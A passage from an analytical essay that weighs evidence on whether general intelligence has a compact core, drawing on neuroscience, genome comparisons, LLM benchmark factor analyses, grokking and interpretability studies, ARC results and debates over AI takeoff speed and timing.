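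More recent surveys of cell types show how much the areas of the cortex have in common. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues at the Allen Institute and elsewhere measured which genes were active in individual cells from eight areas of the human cortex. All eight had the same 24 broad classes of cells, but the proportions of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, varied considerably between areas. The main visual area was the most unusual. It had far more neurons in the layer that receives incoming signals, and some specialised inhibitory neurons of its own. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues found that two distant areas of the mouse cortex shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron but few of their types of excitatory neuron.

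The cortex seems to follow a common plan with substantial local differences. Gene activity doesn't reveal how a cell learns, so the areas may run the same algorithm with different settings, or some of the differences may matter a great deal.

Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, its algorithm might not be simple. The genome would need to describe the repeated circuit only once, but that description could still be long. The cortex is also only part of the brain. The hippocampus, which helps to form memories, and the many small regions that control hunger, fear and sleep have quite different structures, and a person without them couldn't learn to run a company.

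### What animals know at birth

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and one of the researchers behind the artificial-genome experiments, thinks people give learning too much credit. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most of what animals do comes from their genes. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

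Zador explains this with a hypothetical competition between two species. One has 98 per cent of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. If they end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. Learning is an advantage only when it leads to better performance in the end, for instance because the environment changes too quickly for genes to keep up. Each animal has to learn for itself where the fruit trees are, even if it inherits a tendency to look for trees.

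Inherited structure can also make learning faster. A young rat forms a map of its surroundings in the hippocampus the first time it leaves the nest. It learns the places on the map from experience but inherits the ability to make one. Zador thinks something similar may help children learn words and faces from few examples.

This is a serious problem for using the brain as evidence of a short, general learning rule. If children learn quickly because they evolved to know what to look for, a description of the efficient learner has to include that inherited knowledge, which makes it longer. But Zador's best examples are of animals doing what their ancestors did, and inherited knowledge can't fully explain how a student learns organic chemistry. Zador acknowledges that people are an outlier, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

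### From chimpanzees to people

Zador also thinks that human intelligence may be a small step beyond a mouse's. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new biological principle. In 2019 he thought the gap between AI and a mouse might be much larger than the gap between a mouse and a person. His evidence was that AI was far behind a four-year-old in language and reasoning. This no longer describes AI well, but his argument about biology doesn't depend on that comparison.

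The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations. In 2005 an international consortium counted around 35 million single-letter differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes, or 1.2 per cent of the letters it could compare. The true difference is larger. In 2025 Yoo and colleagues published complete genomes of six ape species and found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape's genome doesn't line up letter by letter with that of another species. Much of this is repetitive DNA, which changes quickly and often seems to have little effect.

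If about half of the 35 million single-letter changes happened on the human side, a compact list of those 17.5 million would need about 10.5 bits per change, with 8.9 for the distance to the next change and 1.6 for the new letter. The whole list would fill 23 megabytes, which is an upper limit for the single-letter changes but doesn't count insertions, deletions and rearrangements. Most of the changes do nothing, so the part that made us more intelligent is probably much smaller.

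These figures fit Ngo's view that our ancestors didn't acquire a very different algorithm after they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. But the last six million years show only that the step from an ape to a person was short, not how long a description of the ape would be. Similarly, a software update of a few megabytes can add an important feature to an operating system of several gigabytes, but would be useless without the rest. By Zador's account, our ancestors already had the abilities of a shark about 500 million years ago, and the basic plan of the neocortex was in place about 100 million years ago.

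### Findings that would settle these questions

A program of a few thousand lines would settle the mathematical question if it learned a wide range of unfamiliar work about as quickly as a person does. The choice of universal computer *U* also matters, so the test should include tasks the programmer hadn't thought of. To test Goldblum and colleagues' claim about real data, somebody could ask a hundred companies for the next prediction problem they face and run one fixed learner on all of them. If specialists using methods made for each problem consistently beat it by a wide margin, the shared structure of real data would be less useful than it now appears.

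The genome calculation would be informative if biologists knew how much of the genome shapes the way the brain learns. The most convincing evidence would be a simple simulated brain that grows from a small set of genetic rules and then learns as a young animal does. If the rules filled a few hundred kilobytes, they would be the kind of core Byrnes describes. Such a core probably doesn't exist if every attempt to remove a megabyte of rules makes the simulated animal worse at learning something.

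Maps of the cortex's wiring will be more useful than lists of its cell types. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Similar maps of areas for hearing, movement and planning would show whether one set of wiring rules fits them all. It would be even better to work out a learning algorithm from one area and run it, unchanged, on the signals another area receives.

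To test Zador's argument, researchers could measure whether inherited structure speeds up learning. They could give some networks a compressed set of inherited abilities, start others from random weights, and count how many examples each needs to learn a task largely unrelated to those abilities. Shuvaev and colleagues found that inheritance mostly gave networks a head start rather than faster learning. If that also held for larger networks and more general skills, inherited structure would explain what newborn animals can do, but not how children learn chemistry.

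Geneticists would need to identify which of the millions of genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees affected intelligence. If a few genes that increase the number of neurons account for most of the difference in intelligence, evolution did little more than scale up an existing design. If hundreds of changes to wiring and cell behaviour each contributed a little, evolution instead accumulated many small improvements in only six million years.

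## What trained models show

Researchers can retrain a neural network with one thing changed, which they can't do with human evolution, and then inspect every number inside the network. They can also give hundreds of models the same tests, and people who think AI has a general ability usually begin their argument with these scores.

### One factor in the test scores

Developers compare LLMs using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73. It was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

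Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 models and a range of benchmarks, from school maths to common sense. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores and captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation. The first three components together captured about 97 per cent. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training.

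Later studies also find one large factor, but their estimates of its size differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it explains 75 per cent of the variation in scores among 156 LLMs. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds almost 70 per cent, with up to two smaller factors that chance wouldn't explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds about half. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, and notes that the figure for people is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

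These shares depend heavily on which models a researcher includes. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with spelling ability because both increase with age. Similarly, a sample that mixes old and new LLMs will produce a large common factor even if their abilities have nothing in common except that newer models are better at all of them.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured this effect in 96 versions of recent models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. The first component captured 79 per cent of the variation, and release date accounted for about half of the differences in the main factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, this factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the sample was too small to be sure that it fell at all. Date probably doesn't explain all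 of the correlation between benchmarks. If it accounted for half of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated benchmarks, their scores would correlate at 0.5, but Zhu's benchmarks correlate at 0.79 on average.

Krakauer thinks the common factor has been breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after developers began training models specifically for reasoning. But the later figure comes from only four models, and four models with random scores on four tests would often produce a first component about that large.

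### Thomson's dice

A dominant factor can arise without a single underlying ability. The psychologist Charles Spearman inferred a general ability from the pattern of correlations among people's test scores, but Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate artificial scores that had no general factor and still showed that pattern.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, invented ten "tests", each with a score equal to the sum of certain dice. He used 145 dice in all. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five tests. No die came close to counting towards all ten. If two tests use *n*₁ and *n*₂ dice and have *s* of them in common, their scores correlate at

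*r* = *s* / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂).

For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, and they shared five, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24.

Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for a class of 36 imaginary boys. These marks passed Spearman's mathematical test for a general factor. Thomson also calculated the correlations for ten tests that did have one, because 19 of the dice counted towards every test. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average, and a researcher would have needed to test more than a thousand boys to tell them apart. Thomson added that general ability might still exist, because he had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't detect it.

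Later work has upheld this. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. In an LLM, the dice could correspond to the facts, tricks and habits it picks up in training. An LLM trained for longer on more text would pick up more of them and improve at everything.

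Epoch AI describes the same ambiguity as two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each one because customers want them all.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker component of its data. Models that score high on this component are good at using computers to complete long tasks, and relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, which fits Anthropic's known focus on coding. Epoch AI considers the large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries to be stronger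 evidence. Zhu's results also suggest that one number doesn't fully describe a model's abilities. An average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in tests of paid professional work, and a prediction from three factors accounted for 81 per cent. This small advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared them for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

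### From memorised answers to a compact rule

Researchers can check directly in small networks whether training produces a general rule or a collection of memorized answers. A popular test is addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on problems of this kind. The networks soon got every training example right but did very badly on the others. After far more training than seemed useful, they suddenly began to get the unseen examples right, which the researchers called grokking.

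Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took such a network apart. Their clock had 113 hours, so there were 12,769 possible sums, and the network saw 30 per cent of them. After about 1,400 passes through these examples it had memorised them, and after about 14,000 passes it was also getting nearly all the other sums right. By then it was representing each number as an angle and combining the angles with the rule every trigonometry student learns:

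cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 11 kilobytes, while a program that calculates them fits on one line. So training had produced something close to the shortest description of the task, even though the network was more than large enough to store the table.

The sudden improvement also had a gradual cause. The network had been developing the angle method since soon after it memorised the examples, but the memorised answers masked the method's effect. Scores on unseen sums jumped when training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

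Training removes memorised answers because it includes a small penalty for large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that memorising needs larger weights with every extra example, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. With enough data, the rule therefore incurs a smaller penalty. To test this, they took a network that had learned the rule and trained it further on a much smaller set of examples. It went back to memorising.

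This is the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's claim that training tends to find one pattern that covers many problems. But clock addition has a short, exact rule that covers every case, and founding a company doesn't seem to have one. The experiments also count against the idea that there is only one way to build such an ability. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a small change to the network's design led it to learn a different method of clock addition, although both methods arranged the numbers in circles.

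### How language models add

Ordinary addition also has a short, exact rule, and LLMs see many sums in their training text, so arithmetic is a natural place to look for a compact algorithm inside an LLM.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how several open models, including Meta's Llama 3, do arithmetic, and found a "bag of heuristics". Individual units in the network respond to simple patterns, such as an answer in a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and each unit makes the answers that fit its pattern more likely. For 47 + 38, one group of units might favour answers in the eighties and another might favour answers ending in 5. Together they make 85 the most likely answer, though neither group can add. The heuristics appeared early in training and were still the main source of the models' answers at the end, so no general algorithm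 had replaced them, as happens in grokking.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found, however, that similar models represent numbers on a spiral and add them by something like the rotation in Nanda's network. The two accounts may describe the same mechanism, since a unit that responds to answers ending in 5 also responds to one position on a ten-hour clock.

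The other study, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It found one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. The model also used some of the same parts to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, a task that doesn't look like addition.

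These findings support the accumulation view. Even when a task has a perfect short algorithm, LLMs mostly use many overlapping shortcuts, as Minsky would have expected. But the experiments only cover sums that a model answers immediately. For a long sum, a model can write out each step or run a program, just as a person who has memorised that 6 + 9 is 15 uses this fact in a general method on paper. The general method might exist only in the written steps, and a search through the model's units would then miss it.

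### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the accumulation view into a mathematical theory of LLM training. They suppose that a model's ability consists of separate skills, that it either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful skills first. They also suppose that usefulness falls off steadily, so that the *k*th skill matters in a share of cases proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1). After a model has learned *n* skills, the share of cases it still gets wrong is then roughly proportional to

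1/*n*^α.

If α is 1, a model with ten skills fails in about 6 per cent of cases and a model with a hundred fails in about 0.6 per cent. Real LLMs improve much more slowly. If α is 0.1, having ten times as many skills reduces the remaining errors by only about a fifth. This would explain why developers have needed so much more data and computation for each further gain. It would also explain why the gains have followed such a smooth curve, since models learn each skill abruptly but there are so many skills that average performance changes gradually.

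Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial set of several hundred separate puzzles, and the network learned them one by one, starting with the most common. Their evidence from real LLMs is weaker. They found groups of predictions that seemed to depend on a common skill, such as continuing a numbered list, and some predictions improved suddenly during training. Others improved gradually, and they suggested that these depend on several skills at once. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

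According to the theory, nothing special happens when a model becomes general. If models that learned one skill often gained many others as a result, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Researchers can check for this by training a model in one subject and testing it in another.

### Whether training in one subject helps in others

If LLMs have a compact core, training that strengthens it in mathematics should also improve their planning or science. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested this in more than twenty open models trained for reasoning. Most of the models that improved at maths gained little in other areas, and some got worse in them.

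To find the reason, they trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on maths problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers. The copy trained by reinforcement also improved at other kinds of work, while the one that imitated solutions often lost earlier abilities. So the first group of models may have transferred poorly because of how developers trained them, rather than because maths differs too much from other subjects.

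Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a limit to this when they trained models with reinforcement learning in six areas. The models improved at maths, coding and science even when trained in a different area. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those tasks directly. The researchers point out that the first three areas are common in the text LLMs are initially trained on, and the last three are rare.

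This result fits the simple-learner view best. Reinforcement learning seems to bring out and sharpen what a model has already learned from text, so its gains carry over to other tasks only as far as the text prepared the model for them. Yudkowsky's version of the compact core predicts a different result, because logic puzzles are about as close to the laws of good reasoning as a task can be. He could reply that these models were too small to have learned the core. Other experiments show that narrow training can change an AI's apparent goals very broadly, but they are evidence about alignment more than ability.

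Some ability seems to carry over without any knowledge. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee et al., 2026) first trained a network on grids of cells that change according to randomly chosen rules. To predict the next step, the network had to work out the rule from the earlier steps. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from scratch. The 160 million tokens of meaningless grids helped more than an extra 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

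So the network had learned something general from data with no words or facts in it, probably a way of spotting hidden rules and applying them. Someone who believes intelligence has a compact core would hope to find something like this. The benefit was fairly small, though. The network still needed the text, and its error in predicting that text fell by about 6 per cent at most.

### Very small networks

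François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC puzzles to measure how well a system learns new rules rather than how much it knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2025 several networks thousands of times smaller than an LLM did surprisingly well on these puzzles.

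The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first to attract attention. It has 27 million parameters, and its design imitates how slow and fast processes interact in the brain. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, confirmed a score of 32 per cent on hidden puzzles from the first set, ARC-AGI-1. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then did better with a simpler design and only 7 million parameters. Its model solved about 40 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 6 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

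ARC Prize's analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, attributes most of the improvement to letting the network revise its answer several times and to training on many altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of HRM. The results are therefore weaker evidence that a small mechanism can reason than they first appear.

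ARC Prize also found that little of what the network learned from one puzzle helped it with another. The network normally scored 41 per cent on the public test puzzles, and it still scored 31 per cent when ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs from those puzzles. It identified each puzzle by a label used in training, so it couldn't attempt a new one until somebody had trained it on that puzzle's examples.

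*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights for every puzzle. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids, including the missing one, and it solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles. This shows that compression alone can lead to the right rule. But Liao and Gu designed the network around the symmetries of coloured grids, so some of the information needed to solve the puzzles was built in, and the network would not work on other kinds of problem.

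All of these systems have a short description, but none has wide competence. Like chess programs before them, they show that a narrow task may not need general intelligence even when it seems to. Large general models have since scored much higher. ARC Prize has confirmed a score of 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How much less data people need

The strongest reason to think today's models are missing something is that people learn from far less text than they do. In 2026, several writers disputed how large this human advantage is in a fair comparison.

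Those who think it mostly disappears point to what people already know. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but she has spent about seventeen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) took away some of this advantage in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by changing a simple game so that ladders, enemies and platforms no longer looked like what they were. People finished the original game in less than two minutes, but they needed more than twenty for the changed version and moved around it almost at random. Similarly, a trained LLM can often pick up a new notation from a single example.

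They also point to the size of the brain, which has around 150 trillion connections, over 200 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 has parameters. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same accuracy. Finally, people can practise in their heads. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) similarly learns a model of a game and plans inside it. After about two hours of play per game, it beats people on average across a set of Atari games, though it still does badly at some that require long exploration to find rare rewards.

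On this account, a system can learn from less data only by using more computation on each piece of it. If so, Byrnes is wrong to expect human-level AI on a gaming graphics card.

Byrnes accepts that a teenager has a head start and proposes a fairer test, in which a learning algorithm spends the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets thirty hours of driving lessons. He says no known algorithm would learn to drive this way, because if one could, self-driving companies would have used this much easier method. One of his critics gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of *EfficientZero V2* could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even this optimistic estimate involves far more driving than the thirty hours in Byrnes's test.

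Byrnes also has a good answer to the claim that people get the missing data through their senses. He estimates that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are just as capable as everyone else, except at tasks that need sight. So most of this data can't be essential to general intelligence. He adds that his low estimate of the computation needed comes mainly from guessing how much computation the brain does, so even fully explaining the data gap wouldn't remove his main reason for that estimate.

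Byrnes's critics accept that the core of intelligence may be simple, and that a few hundred lines of code might be enough to train a general AI. They disagree with him about how much computation the code would need, which they put at a thousand or more times what the best consumer graphics card can supply. The dispute is between the simple-learner view and one version of the compact core, and neither supports the view that programmers will have to supply the skills one by one.

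### The predictions of 2021

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a prediction on which their theories disagreed. Ngo claimed that AIs would be better than a "village idiot" at scientific research before anyone built general AI. He said that even a village idiot has the core of general intelligence, which Yudkowsky said chimpanzees lack. He also argued that because a village idiot's brain works in much the same way as Einstein's, it would be strange if narrow AI stopped improving somewhere in the small gap between them.

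Yudkowsky replied that he suspected training an AI without much general intelligence would stop improving it before it reached the level of the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction. They then agreed that "village idiot" suggests somebody with a damaged mind, and switched to a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought such a person was far above GPT-3, the best-known LLM of the time. He said that with a year of paid training, the person could learn to write better nonsense about economics than GPT-3 did.

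Ngo also forecast more broadly that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research while they were still short of general AI. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachines.

Mathematics has gone largely as Ngo expected. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another of its models. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the rest could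 contain errors.

Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to imagine a future GPT that could debate an economics professor competently. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or copied from the internet, and said that copied points would have nothing to do with science. Machine-checked proofs of new theorems meet this stricter standard of novelty. No person at the 10th percentile could produce them, whatever their training.

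AI has done less well at other kinds of research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Epoch AI and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ask models to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best score in July was 56 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The 10th-percentile person would fail at these tasks too, so Ngo's first claim still holds, but his forecast that AI would be superhuman at many kinds of research has so far come true only in part.

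Yudkowsky's suspicion is harder to judge, because it was about training *without much general intelligence*. He was wrong if LLMs have little of it, since they do better than the 10th-percentile person at almost every research task that can be set in writing. But if they have a lot of it, he can say that training found the core and that the prediction never applied to them. He had no independent way to measure general intelligence in 2021, and without one the prediction can't be shown to be wrong. He had also told Ngo that he didn't trust scientific peer review, so a well-reviewed paper by an AI wouldn't have counted against him. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

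A few weeks later, in Shah and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he expected the shortcuts that AIs use to become gradually less shallow, until AIs could make the sort of plan Yudkowsky worries about. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change between having lots of shortcuts and really planning. Five years of steadily better LLMs look more like what Shah expected, but steady progress can look abrupt from outside, as the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 show.

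ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when ARC Prize released the games in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with ARC Prize's standard software. Astra scored 99.9 per cent the same day with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context during play.

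The three views explain this last difference differently. Yudkowsky's side would say that the model could already work out the games and lacked only a decent memory. People who hold the accumulation view can answer that the memory is part of the ability, since an engineer had to add it and somebody will have to add something else for the next kind of task. On the simple-learner view, Astra's training had already taught it a great deal about exploring unfamiliar games, and the score mostly measures how well the software let it use that knowledge.

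These views differ more usefully in how they explain why AI is so uneven. Byrnes would say that a system that proves new theorems but can't run a small business lacks the core of general intelligence, and that accumulating benchmark results won't supply it. On the accumulation view, AI is uneven because developers have spent more money on math and programming, since proofs and programs are easier to check than business decisions. The simple-learner view gives nearly the same explanation, but predicts that the gap will close once models can learn from a few months on the job. If an LLM became good at running businesses without any training aimed at business, that would be strong evidence against the accumulation view.

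## From a compact core to sudden and early arrival

If general intelligence has a compact core, general AI might arrive early, suddenly, or both. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff but is vague about when it will happen, whereas *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that it might be safest to start early and progress gradually.

Sudden arrival and early arrival are easy to confuse because people count from different points. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will build a slightly worse version of general AI before anybody builds the real thing, and that the worse version will already transform the world. On this view, a gradual takeoff means that AI has large effects sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect the large effects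 at a later date. Both can be right, since Christiano was counting back from superintelligence (AI far beyond people in nearly everything) and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021.

### How many insights are missing

In a toy model not fitted to any data, general AI requires a certain number of new insights, researchers find them one after another, and the next one is equally likely to turn up in any year, however long people have been looking. If each insight takes 10 years on average, the average wait is 10 years when one is missing and 50 years when five are. So if simplicity means that fewer insights are needed, it brings the date forward, provided that each insight is equally hard to find.

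Someone who believes in a compact core has no particular reason to assume this, because one deep insight could easily take longer to find than five ordinary ones. The time saved also shrinks if researchers can look for all five insights at once. They then wait only for the slowest, which takes about 23 years on average (10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)) rather than 50.

Suppose two forecasters agree on an average wait of 20 years, but one thinks a single insight is missing and the other thinks fifty are missing and that each takes about five months. With one insight, the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is e^(−*t*/20), which gives the figures in the first column.

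| | One missing insight | Fifty missing insights |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 20 years | 20 years |
| Median wait | 14 years | 20 years |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 22 per cent | Almost zero |
| Chance of a wait above 40 years | 14 per cent | Almost zero |
| Insights found a year before arrival | 0 | About 46 |

With fifty insights, the lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel out, so the second forecaster can be 80 per cent sure that general AI will take between 16 and 24 years. The first forecaster's 80 per cent range is 2 to 46 years. Since people usually quote medians, the first forecaster will also seem to expect general AI six years sooner, even though both forecasts have the same average.

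A year before general intelligence arrives, researchers would have nearly all of it working if it is made of many parts, but nothing to show if it has a simple core. This difference doesn't depend on how hard the insights are to find. Simplicity therefore supports a sudden arrival more firmly than an early one, because the date depends on how hard the missing insight is to find, and the insight's being short is only weak evidence about that.

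Past failure also matters more if only one insight is missing, because there is no partial progress to set against it. Suppose that when AI research began in the 1950s, someone thought it equally likely that the insight would take 10 years on average or 100. Seventy years without success would make the 100-year average over 500 times as likely as the 10-year one. Counting calendar years exaggerates this, because far more people and computers have joined the search recently. Even so, people who think the core is still missing should treat the failure so far as evidence that it is hard to find, and expect it later than they otherwise would.

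### What else suddenness requires

If a technology is simple, people should be able to discover it in a few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a large advance. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out this argument and finds it weak. The group measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. A 2007 jump in the ratings of chess programs, for example, equaled slightly over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years are rare, and the group had verified only around five in any technology. People have invented many simple things, so if simplicity regularly caused large jumps, large jumps should be more common.

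AI Impacts also points out that if people already have the algorithm, they may only need more hardware to run it, which would normally mean continuous progress. So someone who thinks LLMs already contain the core of intelligence has less reason to expect a jump than Byrnes, who thinks they don't.

Finding even a single missing insight brings a jump only if everything before it was of little use. A combination lock with four dials opens suddenly because it stays shut until all four are right, whereas a house becomes more useful with each finished room. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the sudden case as a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further and holds that any system without general intelligence will be useless for intellectual progress. This is hard to defend now that LLMs have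 proved new theorems. Either they already have general intelligence or a system can do valuable intellectual work without it.

The brain's evolution is some evidence against the combination lock analogy. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to survive. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, unless it is so simple that evolution found it in a single step. The commenter conceded that one innovation might still account for most of the total value.

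Another commenter answered that engineers needn't follow evolution's order. Inventors developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This is a good reply for researchers who copy the brain, but it is less relevant to those who build learning algorithms by trial and error, because they keep the changes that help, much as evolution does.

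The other evidence from evolution is the short step from apes to people. AI Impacts doubts that this step was a jump in the traits evolution was selecting for. Evolution favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and our ancestors may not have been unusually good at this compared with earlier hominids. If evolution had always selected for technological ability, it might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse engineers than people. AI developers do select for useful work, so they should be more likely to produce systems with such intermediate abilities.

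### Byrnes's estimates

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once the right kind of AI is doing anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. His upper limit for the calendar time is two years, enough for a team of fifteen to do 30 person-years of work. His lower limit is zero, because a single training run might pass both points within the same week. By comparison, he says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, implies millions of person-years of research for the same gap.

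The training run Byrnes has in mind would use one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, or about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. At the rate a commenter gives for a somewhat larger run, it would cost about $13,000. Byrnes thinks researchers would in practice use ten or so data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Few people would use the new AI before it became superintelligent, because any engineer who could turn it into a product would do better to spend the time improving it.

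These estimates rest partly on a contrast with LLMs. An LLM quickly gains a lot of ability by imitating human text, and Byrnes thinks this ability has a natural ceiling at what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess and Go. He argues that reaching the level of a skilled person would take most of the work, and that any AI able to get that far could keep improving with little extra effort. It could also have more neurons than a person, run faster, care more about ideas than status, and share what it learned with its copies. AI that does AI research could speed up progress further, but he thinks it would arrive too late to make much difference.

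He starts counting when the new AI does things that LLMs can't do, which makes the interval shorter than it might sound. LLMs keep improving, and if one could do nearly everything a person can, a new kind of AI would have to be almost superhuman before he started counting. The interval could then be very short even if the new AI had been improving steadily for years.

Byrnes's estimate for the date is much vaguer, at "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025. He defends the five-year end by pointing out that LLMs went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, and that some of that time went to building data centres and training experts, which wouldn't delay the next kind of AI. To people who think 25 years is too long, he answers that valuable ideas sometimes stay undiscovered for decades, and that the researchers he follows don't seem close. He uses simplicity mainly to answer people who think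 the brain is too complicated to understand within 25 years. The belief in a compact core therefore gives him a takeoff of at most two years, but a twenty-year range for the date.

### Whether somebody would have found it already

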